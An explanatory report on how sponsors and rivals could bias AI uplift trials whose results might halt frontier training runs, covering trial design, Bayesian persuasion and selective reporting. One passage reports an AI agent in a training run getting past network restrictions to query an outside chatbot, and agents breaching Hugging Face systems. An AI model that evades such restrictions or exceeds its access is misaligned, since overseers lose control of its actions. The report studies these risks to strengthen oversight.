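# How sponsors could bias AI uplift trials that can halt training, and which safeguards limit it

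## What is an uplift trial, and what changes when its result can stop a training run?

An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that compares people who have an AI system with people who do not, on the same task. The difference in performance between the two groups is the uplift. Researchers have run such trials in software engineering, law and customer service. The trials in this report concern biological and chemical weapons, and their participants work on harmless tasks that stand in for steps a weapon-maker would have to master. Developers and governments want this evidence because most other tests evaluate the AI system alone. A model may answer written biology questions better than specialists and still fail to help a beginner complete real laboratory work.

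*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes different uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it for the help AI gives bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. The word suggests improvement, but the measured difference can be zero or negative.

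### The parts of a trial

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, has all the parts of an uplift trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the pilot was run.

The designers of an uplift trial first define the target user, the kind of person whose possible misuse the trial is meant to represent, and specify that person's skill, time and resources. The Los Alamos team had in mind someone working more or less alone with no laboratory experience. The choice of target user also determines what counts as success. Finishing the task may be enough for a lone actor who wants to cause a disturbance, while the quantity produced may matter for an actor with a more specific aim.

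Recruitment comes next. Nobody can recruit real attackers, so students, professionals and domain experts usually stand in for them, according to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 16 practitioners about their uplift trials. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and mostly recruited whoever was available through partner organisations, social media and direct outreach. Los Alamos used ten of its own employees as participants.

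Researchers then randomly choose who gets the AI system, so that talent and patience differ between the groups only by luck. The Los Alamos team put five people in each group. Unlike people in a placebo-controlled drug trial, participants in an uplift trial know which group they are in, so their expectations about AI affect the result. Cheating is also easier, because control participants who want a chatbot can usually find one.

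The AI arm is the group given the AI system, which is a particular model with particular filters and tools. The provider may change these during the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that what was nominally the same model had begun to refuse more requests. The control arm is the comparison group. It usually has only the internet, though some studies have given it human experts or other software instead. Uplift is the difference between the two arms' performance, so a better-equipped control arm lowers it even when the AI system has not changed. At Los Alamos, the AI arm had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the control arm had only the internet.

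The task has to be safe, and hard enough that few people finish it without AI. If most of the control arm succeeds, AI has little room to raise the success rate. The Los Alamos team chose a common three-day laboratory task with harmless materials and concluded afterwards that it had been too easy, though staff had also helped participants who got stuck. A task covers only one route to a harmful end, so finding no uplift on it doesn't rule out uplift on other routes.

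For the outcome, designers prefer something that does not depend on an observer's opinion, such as completion, yield or time taken. The analysis then compares the arms, either by subtracting one success rate from the other, which gives uplift in percentage points, or by dividing them, which gives a ratio. The Los Alamos figures, with the subtraction done, are these:

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Uplift |
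|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 points |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20 points |

Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but say the study was too small for statistical significance. Even if AI access had made no difference, random assignment would have produced a first-attempt gap of at least 40 percentage points, in one direction or the other, about half the time. This estimate comes from Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of dividing the participants.

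### Why the result belongs to the model and its user together

Elicitation is everything that people do to draw out what a model can do: prompts, tools, user training, time, and removal of refusals. Write p(m, e, u) for the chance that user u completes the task with model m under elicitation e, and p(u) for the same user's chance without the model. The trial estimates

uplift = p(m, e, u) − p(u)

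and nothing in that one number separates m from e or u. A low figure may come from a weak model. It may equally come from a strong model with poor prompts, or from participants who had never used a chatbot before. Under-elicitation means drawing out less help than the target user could get from the model, and over-elicitation means drawing out more.

The Los Alamos team encountered this problem while preparing the pilot. They first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that worked through video and speech as well as text. Volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button that didn't exist on their equipment. Switching to o1 with "deep research" mode on seemed to fix the problem, although users then complained that long answers slowed them down. Because the model and interface changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed. Still, a trial of the earlier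 set-up would have been recorded as a measurement of how much ChatGPT helps novices.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, makes the same point in its lessons from the Active Site trial, a much larger laboratory study. METR says such trials measure a model's maximum capability combined with participants' ability to use it, and that outsiders may need months to build the tools that make a new model more useful. One practitioner in Paskov and colleagues' study pointed out that a trial measures how well people use a model now, while a safety decision often depends on how well they will use it after a few years of practice. Nobody can recruit participants with that practice today, so designers have to approximate it through training and tools, and judge how far to go.

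### From evidence to a halt rule

A halt rule requires a developer or state to stop a training run if a trial produces a specified result. This report uses an invented example throughout, in which the developer must stop if the success rate in the AI arm is at least 15 percentage points higher than in the control arm. METR mentions the same figure as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find, but does not propose it as a trigger.

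Suppose each arm has 100 people and the threshold for stopping the run is an uplift of 15 percentage points. If 36 people succeed with AI and 18 without, the uplift is 18 points and the run stops. With four fewer successes in the AI arm, the uplift would be 14 points and the run would continue. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 18 points, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 6 to 30. The same data would therefore stop the run under a rule based on the estimate alone, but not under a rule that requires the whole interval to lie above 15.

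The drafters must also say which model the trial tests. The final model does not exist until the training run ends, so participants would have to use an intermediate version or a predecessor. Trials are also slow. METR counted four new frontier models launched during the Active Site trial.

Today, decision-makers weigh most uplift results against other evidence. If they treat 14 points and 18 points as much the same, a sponsor (the body that commissions or pays for the trial) has little reason to fight over the gap. They can also discount a study they suspect of bias. Under a binding rule, a small gap can decide whether training halts, and officials can no longer discount the result. In the example, suppose the true uplift under a fair design is 18 points. Given sampling luck, the chance of a halt is then roughly 69 per cent. A design that quietly takes four points off the true figure lowers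 that chance to about 44 per cent. If a halt would lose the developer a great deal of money or its lead over a rival, a small change to the user training that has this effect is worth about a quarter of that loss.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects this behaviour around the opposite kind of clause, one that relaxes a limit on AI development once some condition holds. Companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the condition regardless of its purpose, and other actors might spend resources on keeping the limit in place after it was no longer needed. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a condition that imposes a halt, which companies would try to avoid meeting and other actors might try to trigger. The distinction between a trial that informs a decision and one that binds it is not sharp. A result that only informs can still damage a reputation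 or delay a release, and an official who always follows the trial makes its result binding in practice. An advisory trial therefore still creates an incentive to bias the result, though a weaker one.

### Where halt commitments stand in late 2026

No halt rule tied to a human uplift trial appears to be in force, and the nearest provisions turn on other things.

Treaty drafts mostly base their limits on computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Their draft also lets a technical body pause a monitored run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but gives no test or number for judging this. They say they would prefer limits based on capability, but nobody can confidently predict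 a model's capabilities before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise bases its proposed "pause button" on a computing threshold.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) comes closer, proposing a treaty under which government AI safety institutes would audit large models during development and states would pause any model whose risk the institutes judged unacceptable. It also discusses the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that evaluators should work backwards from tests convincing enough to justify a pause. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Under the proposed treaty, such a trial could inform the institutes' judgement but would not replace it.

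Existing law concentrates on testing and disclosure. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 provide for public reporting of safety evaluations. A duty to evaluate or report does not by itself require a developer to stop training at a given level of uplift.

Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped the company's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

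Developers have nevertheless stopped training for reasons unrelated to uplift trials. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, each time on grounds it chose itself. In August it paused some frontier training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as background a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents, and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was also revising its Preparedness Framework, which defines such levels. In September OpenAI paused again after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported that month in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses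 internet curbs*. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving to each new stage.

The most recent proposal would tie limits to measured capability. OpenAI's leaders want shared standards that cap how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. They would base the caps on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI left open who would enforce the caps, and its chief scientist conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

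### Whether such trials suit yes-or-no decisions

After their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues doubted that uplift studies should produce verdicts at all. They argue that participants differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis testing to make sense. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how the AI system helps or misleads them. The red button is a good example, because it pointed to equipment advice as a place where developers might add safeguards, and a success rate alone would have hidden it. They also think regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" situation that demands one unambiguous answer.

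That last premise fails once somebody adopts a halt rule. A training run either continues or stops, and a rule without a threshold leaves the decision to whoever reads the detailed record, who may well be the developer. Setting the threshold later also has a known problem. Righetti observes in *dangerous capability tests should be harder* that when models pass a dangerous-capability test, experts can still raise credible objections to what the pass means, and companies move on to a harder test. METR therefore wants developers to think beforehand about which results would trigger safeguards.

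The objection is strongest against significance tests and small samples, but a threshold requires neither. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends estimates with confidence intervals over yes-or-no tests of significance, and drafters can apply a threshold to an estimate. The pilot shows that a threshold can misfire badly when the trial is small. With five people in each arm, each participant accounts for 20 percentage points of that arm's result, so any advantage for the AI arm would trigger the 15-point rule, and all three rows of the Los Alamos results would have stopped a training run. A usable rule would have to set a minimum number of participants as well as a threshold. It might also require several trials to agree, since Paskov and colleagues advise against basing policy on any single trial.

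## Who gains from a high result, and who from a low one?

A developer whose training run stops loses time and money, and its competitors may gain from the delay. The result each party wants therefore depends largely on which developers the halt rule covers. If it covers only the tested developer, a halt gives every rival time to catch up, but if it covers all developers, a halt may even suit one that was falling behind.

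### Whom the halt binds

The table assumes that a halt freezes the parties it binds at their current position, that they all obey it, and that each competitor cares only about its place in the race. "Low" means the party prefers a result below the threshold, and "high" means it prefers one above it. Developers lead or trail other developers, and states lead or trail other states.

| Party | Only the tested developer must halt | Its whole country must halt | Everyone must halt |
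|---|---|---|---|
| Tested developer, leading | Low | Low, or high if only domestic rivals are catching up | Low, or high if others are catching up |
| Tested developer, trailing | Low | High if a domestic leader is pulling away, otherwise low | High if the leader is pulling away, otherwise low |
| Its government, leading | Low | Low | Low, or high if others are catching up |
| Its government, trailing | Low | Low | High if the leader is pulling away, otherwise low |
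| Domestic rival developer, leading | High | Low, or high if only domestic rivals are catching up | Low, or high if others are catching up |
| Domestic rival developer, trailing | High | High if a domestic leader is pulling away, otherwise low | High if the leader is pulling away, otherwise low |
| Rival state, leading | High | High | Low, or high if others are catching up |
| Rival state, trailing | High | High | High if the leader is pulling away, otherwise low |
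| Safety-minded funder or evaluator | High, unless it trusts this developer more than its rivals | High, unless it trusts this country's developers more than foreign ones | High |

A halt also delays the revenue from a developer's next model. This delay, which the table leaves out, gives every developer that would have to stop a reason to prefer a low result. A government's preference is weaker when only one firm must stop and another domestic firm can take its place.

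Public statements suggest that the leading states think in these terms. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and calling fear of AI a "hoax". An administration with that view would want a low result from any trial that could stop American developers alone. Chinese state media have been suspicious even of a shared slowdown. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, the Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

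Even a state without a leading AI developer may prefer a low result, because a halt abroad would delay new models, though it would not cut off existing ones. The British government has been assessing how much losing access to leading American models would damage its economy and security, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests those models.

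A state that feared the technology itself enough would set these preferences aside and want the trial to be accurate, whatever its place in the race. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-party race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the harm from losing control of AI can outweigh the benefit of winning. In one of the model's four outcomes, both parties pause. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints, and this ends only when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as more harmful.

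A safety-minded funder or evaluator has no model to sell, but its opinions may still lead it to prefer one result. A funder who thinks AI development is too fast may welcome any result that halts it, but may hesitate if only the developer it considers most careful would have to stop. Evaluators also have an interest in further trials. METR proposes running large trials about every six months and hopes that Active Site, the organisation behind a laboratory trial METR helped with, will expand. Even so, the organisers of that trial published its finding of no significant effect on completing the core tasks, which led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

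Critics also look at who pays the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that METR has ties to Anthropic through a funder, Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article acknowledges that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Such ties could give an evaluator a motive to alter findings, but they are not evidence that anyone did. It is also unclear which results the ties would favor, since an evaluator friendly to Anthropic might want low results for Anthropic's models and high results for everyone else's.

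### Developers that might want a high result

According to the table, a developer would hope for a high result mainly when a halt would also stop a competitor. A developer could also want a high result because it can lead to rules that burden competitors more than the developer, or because it can advertise what the model can do.

The first motive depends on what a high result triggers. In November 2026 Amodei proposed principles for American AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), government bodies or approved third parties would test leading models, and the authorities could block training or release if a model above a certain capability level lacked matching safeguards. The testing would concentrate on areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for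 a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Under such a rule, high uplift would stop only developers whose safeguards fall short, so a developer with better safeguards than its competitors could welcome high results across the industry.

Critics have accused Anthropic of something close to this for more than a year. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

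Kahn reports that Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and that Amodei answered at length this time. Sacks argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He writes that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

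The exemptions address the complaint about start-ups better than the one about competitors of similar size, because a rule that applies only to the most capable models can still favour whichever leading developer has prepared for it. Vice-president JD Vance was suspicious more generally, saying that developers' requests for regulation came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*).

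In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, said it was too dangerous for public release, and gave a small group of organisations access for cybersecurity work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, accused the company of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity experts agreed the model's capabilities mattered, though some doubted the most alarming claims. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company released a Mythos-class model to the public two months later. That could mean that the first warning was exaggerated, or that Anthropic had used the two months to add safeguards.

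Altman had an interest in making the accusation, and OpenAI later issued its own warning about Astra. Amodei defended Anthropic's warnings in August against a similar complaint from an investor. He said that public hostility to AI came from a crisis of trust and that a glitzy marketing campaign would not fix it.

In September TechRadar objected that none of the companies calling for a slower pace had named a model it would delay. On 30 November Anthropic named one, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. A company that only wanted publicity could get it more easily. But smaller research runs continued, and UA.News points out that Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, raising $81.3 billion, so investors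 were watching closely.

These accusations concern essays, lobbying and product announcements, not rigged uplift trials, but they show that observers already suspect developers of overstating danger. A trial would be a tempting place to do it. The tasks in the Active Site trial were basic molecular biology, so a large uplift there would also give ordinary laboratories a reason to buy the model. This motive is strongest when the trial is only advisory. Under a binding halt rule, the same result would stop the developer's next training run, a loss that would usually outweigh the publicity.

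### What one design choice is worth

Suppose a halt would cost the developer $500 million, and a fair design gives a 40 per cent chance of one. The expected loss is $200 million. A design that cuts the chance to 20 per cent halves that loss, so it is worth $100 million to the developer. The Active Site trial, apparently the largest laboratory trial so far, cost $1.9 million according to METR. A developer that sponsored such a trial would recover its full cost if control over the design lowered the chance of a halt by only 0.4 percentage points.

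The $500 million figure is invented, but it is modest for a leading developer. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August, about $6 billion a month. If that growth depended on new models, a halt that delayed it by a month would lower monthly revenue by about $500 million until the company caught up. Some of the growth would surely continue without new models, but a halt could last much longer than a month.

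The risk of exposure makes steering the result less valuable, but the penalty must be large to deter it. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, being caught must cost the developer more than $1 billion to make a $100 million manipulation unprofitable.

Even an honestly run test can attract a developer whose model should fail it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that standard hypothesis tests don't account for what the tested company stands to gain. It compares the fee for taking a test with the size of the market that a pass opens. If a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of dangerous models and a pass is worth $500 million, an attempt is worth $25 million on average to a developer that knows its model is dangerous. If each attempt cost $1.9 million, the developer would try, and would try again if the rules allowed it.

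A rival can make the same calculation about raising the chance of a halt. But it rarely pays for the tested developer's trial, so it usually has less direct control than the sponsor and has to use other means, such as funding a second trial or lobbying over the official trial's design.

### Persuading an authority that knows the sponsor's motive

A sponsor can benefit from controlling a trial without falsifying anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but may choose which investigation to run. The judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction and that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. She reasons perfectly from the evidence, but still convicts 60 per cent of defendants.

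The same arithmetic applies to a halt rule. Suppose a model is either dangerous or safe, and the authority halts training if it puts the probability of danger above 50 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, the authority does whatever the trial's designer prefers. Before the trial, everyone puts the probability of danger at 30 per cent. Imagine 100 such models, 30 dangerous and 70 safe.

With no further evidence, the authority lets all 100 continue. A sponsor that fears a halt cannot do better than that, so it wants an uninformative trial, such as one with too few participants for any result to change anyone's mind.

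A rival designing the trial would want it to raise the alarm for all 30 dangerous models and for some safe ones too. The authority acts on an alarm only if at least half of the models that set it off are dangerous, so the rival can let at most 30 of the 70 safe models, or 43 per cent, set it off. Training then halts for 60 of the 100 models, the most any design can halt, and half of those halts are mistakes.

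Now suppose that everyone starts from a 70 per cent probability of danger, so that 70 of the 100 models are dangerous and 30 are safe. Without evidence the authority halts them all. The rival is content with a trial that reveals nothing, while the sponsor needs one that can change the authority's mind. Its best design clears all 30 safe models and also misses 30 of the 70 dangerous ones, again three-sevenths. Half of the cleared models are then dangerous, which puts the authority exactly at 50 per cent, and the tie goes to the sponsor. The sponsor avoids a halt 60 per cent of the time. These are the numbers of halts per 100 models:

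| Probability of danger before the trial | Trial that reveals nothing | Trial that reveals the truth | Sponsor's best design | Rival's best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 70 per cent | 100 | 70 | 40 | 100 |

A sponsor's enthusiasm for testing may depend on what the authority already believes. A developer would prefer no informative trial if the authority isn't worried, but would volunteer for a trial that sometimes misses danger if it is.

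When the starting probability p is below the threshold t, the rival can trigger a halt with probability p/t. When p is above t, the sponsor can avoid a halt with probability (1 − p)/(1 − t). The threshold matters a great deal. If the authority halts at 20 per cent instead of 50, a starting probability of 30 per cent is enough for a halt. The sponsor then has to supply real evidence, but a well-chosen design still lets it avoid a halt 87.5 per cent of the time (0.7 ÷ 0.8). The tie rule matters much less, since a rival that had to push the authority to 51 per cent instead of 50 would trigger a halt 59 per cent of the time instead of 60.

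A 50 per cent threshold suits an authority that considers a wrongful halt as bad as a missed danger. Robertson studies a judge who minds convicting the innocent far more than acquitting the guilty. He finds that the prosecutor still gains from choosing the evidence, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate how much she wants to avoid convicting the innocent.

The model makes other strong assumptions. The authority knows exactly how the designer built the trial. The designer can freely choose any pattern of alarms, does not know beforehand whether the AI model is dangerous, and cannot hide the outcome. There is only one designer, and competition between two would change the result. Real sponsors cannot tune a trial's errors this precisely, which makes the 60 per cent figures upper limits. But real authorities seldom know every design choice, and a sponsor can mislead them in ways the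 model rules out.

Everyone in the example also starts from the same belief. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study the case where beliefs differ. This case matters when a developer sincerely believes its model is safe. Suppose the authority puts the probability of danger at 70 per cent and the developer puts it at 5 per cent. The developer expects a trial that reveals the truth to clear its model 95 per cent of the time and the best slanted design to clear it 97 per cent of the time, so it sees almost nothing to gain from the slant. If it shared the authority's belief, it would expect the slant to double its chances, from 30 to 60 per cent.

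A designer may also have to guess what the authority believes. The prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors had all used the best slanted design, half of those convicted would be guilty, and the true rate of guilt would be 20 per cent. Under a new halt rule, a sponsor would have no past decisions to learn from and could easily misjudge how much reassurance the authority needed.

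### Choosing when to stop and what to show

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a sponsor, such as a drug company seeking approval, that gathers evidence piece by piece in public and chooses only when to stop, rather than designing any test it likes. Choosing when to stop is nearly as good for the sponsor as designing the test. Each new piece of evidence may move the authority's belief in either direction, but the expected change is zero. If the authority again starts with a 70 per cent probability of danger, and the sponsor keeps testing until that probability reaches either the 50 per cent it needs or 100 per cent, its chance of reaching 50 first is (100 − 70)/(100 − 50), which is 60 per cent. As the costs of research and delay approach zero, the outcome matches Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

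When a trial takes more money or time, the sponsor gives up sooner on an unpromising model. The expense would hardly deter a developer with $500 million at stake, but the time might. The Active Site trial took four people's full attention for more than a year, according to METR.

An authority can defend itself by fixing its standard of evidence in advance. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, if research is free and immediate, this forces the sponsor to continue until the truth is clear, and neither kind of mistake occurs. If research is costly, a very strict standard leads the sponsor to abandon the work early, so an authority that can commit to a standard does better with a more lenient one.

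Both findings depend on drug makers needing evidence, because they cannot sell a drug until they have made the case for it. Under a halt rule, training continues until somebody demonstrates danger, so a developer that expects evidence of danger can avoid producing it. A fixed standard would have the same effect on AI developers only if they had to show low uplift before they could train further.

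Sponsors may also choose which evidence the authority sees. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines whether a decision-maker is worse off when a biased researcher draws a large sample and presents only the most favourable part. The answer depends on the shape of the random error. Selection helps a decision-maker who knows about it if the error follows a bell curve, but does harm if the error is exponential, which produces more extreme values at the top.

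For example, suppose that under the 15-point rule the true uplift is 18 points, and that each trial of 100 people per arm has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If a sponsor runs five trials and reports only the lowest result, that result will average about 11 points, 7 too low, with a standard deviation of only about 4. An authority that knew about all five trials could add the 7 points back and get a better estimate than a single trial would give, but one that knew of only the reported trial would take the 11 at face value. The chance of a halt would then fall from 69 per cent with a single trial to about 16 per cent, because all five results would have to be 15 or above.

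Di Tillio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to researchers who subvert random assignment, for example by steering the healthiest patients into the treatment group. A sponsor that wanted a low figure in an uplift trial would steer the most capable participants into the control arm. The reassuring half of their result holds only if the authority knows how much selection took place, and a sponsor that secretly interferes with random assignment is unlikely to disclose that.

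### Bias without bad faith

The sponsor described above deliberately picks a design for the result it will probably give. In motivated reasoning, by contrast, people's interests affect what they find convincing without their noticing. Lawfare raised this possibility in a largely admiring discussion of Amodei's essays, saying that his stake in Anthropic may "directly or indirectly" alter his analysis of AI policy.

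Motivated reasoning can easily influence trial design, because many design choices have no single right answer. METR notes that 40 per cent of participants in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image to the AI system, although images might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed. A designer who works for an AI developer might conclude that real novices behave like this and leave the next trial unchanged. A designer who worries about biological weapons might conclude that a determined attacker would learn to use images, and add a training session. Both could defend their choice honestly, but each would have chosen the design more likely to confirm what they already thought.

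The same thing can happen after the data arrive. A team that is sure its model is harmless will look hard for the mistake behind a high result, such as participants who cheated or a task that was too easy, but may accept a low result without rechecking it. Sincere confidence removes most of the reason to choose a slanted trial, as the 95 and 97 per cent figures showed, but it does not prevent uneven checking.

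*Whose Bias?* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021) presents a related model in which the police gather costly evidence to convince a decision-maker, and one of the two is too sure from the start that the defendant is guilty. An innocent defendant always prefers an unbiased decision-maker but may be better off if the police have some bias than if they have none. If the amount of bias is fixed, the defendant may still prefer that the decision-maker has it rather than the police. The model does not cover how a financial interest might produce this overconfidence.

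Deliberate and unintentional bias call for different remedies. A large fine changes the incentives for a sponsor that biases a trial on purpose, but it has little effect on researchers who believe they have done nothing wrong. Investigators also won't find an email ordering a lower result if nobody gave the order. The four-point distortion that made a halt much less likely in the earlier example could come from four separate judgement calls worth one point each, and each might look reasonable to the person who made it.

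## Which design choices raise or lower the measured uplift, and by how much?

In February 2026, two teams published studies of how much AI helps beginners with biology. In one, a laboratory trial, slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. In the other, an on-screen study, people with AI answered correctly more than three times as often as people without it. The two teams used largely the same AI models, so the gap comes mostly from the tasks, the participants and other features of the design. A sponsor could choose or influence many of these.

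### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The team randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to an AI arm (77 people) or a control arm (76). The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in all.

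Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, but with harmless materials. The three core tasks were cell culture, DNA assembly and production of a harmless virus. The other two were a pipetting exercise and an RNA measurement. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods.

The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The control arm could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had access to AI.

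The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm (5.2 per cent) and five in the control arm (6.6 per cent) achieved it. That is an uplift of minus 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from minus 9.9 to 6.9. The team had planned the trial around much higher success rates:

| Task | AI arm, planned | Control arm, planned | AI arm, observed | Control arm, observed |
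|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58% | 53% | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 85.5% | 58.5% | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 63% | 42% | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 40.4% | 18.8% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Experts and experienced forecasters also predicted success rates that were too high, at 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. The low actual rates reduced the trial's statistical power, leaving only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so doubling them here means raising the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. Active Site points out that when successes are this rare, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI arm would have made the uplift positive.

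AI looked more useful on other measures. The AI arm had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### The on-screen study

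Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and computer exercises from eight test sets. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, with AI on one task and without it on the next. The other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, typically did one longer exercise each, either with AI or without it.

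AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, an uplift of about 12 percentage points, or about 3.4 times the rate without AI. On three of the four sets for which the team had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it. The paper describes the overall result as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Training could continue under the 15-point halt rule, though "four times more accurate" sounds like a reason to stop it. Whoever writes a halt rule therefore has to specify which of these figures it uses.

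Several differences between the studies could explain why one found so much more uplift. For example, laboratory work needs manual skill, and participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Because the studies differ in so many design choices, comparing their headline results cannot show how much each choice matters. The table shows whether each choice tends to raise or lower measured uplift, though the evidence is much better for some choices than for others.

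| Choice | Tends to lower measured uplift | Tends to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and refusals | Older model, filters on | Newest model, filters off |
| Prompts and tools | Plain chat window | Tested prompts, specialised tools |
| User training | Little or none | Long practice on similar tasks |
| Session length | Too short for either arm, or long enough for the control arm to catch up | Long enough for the AI arm only |
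| Participants' skill | People new to AI | Experienced AI users |
| Pay | Unknown | Unknown |
| Attendance | Counting everyone | Counting regular attenders |
| Control arm | Expert help, key documents, leaked AI access | Ordinary internet, strictly policed |
| Task difficulty | Almost nobody or almost everybody succeeds without AI | Somewhat under half succeed without AI |
| Outcome | One strict outcome | Best of several outcomes |
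| Sample size | No effect on average | No effect on average |

### The model, its filters and its tools

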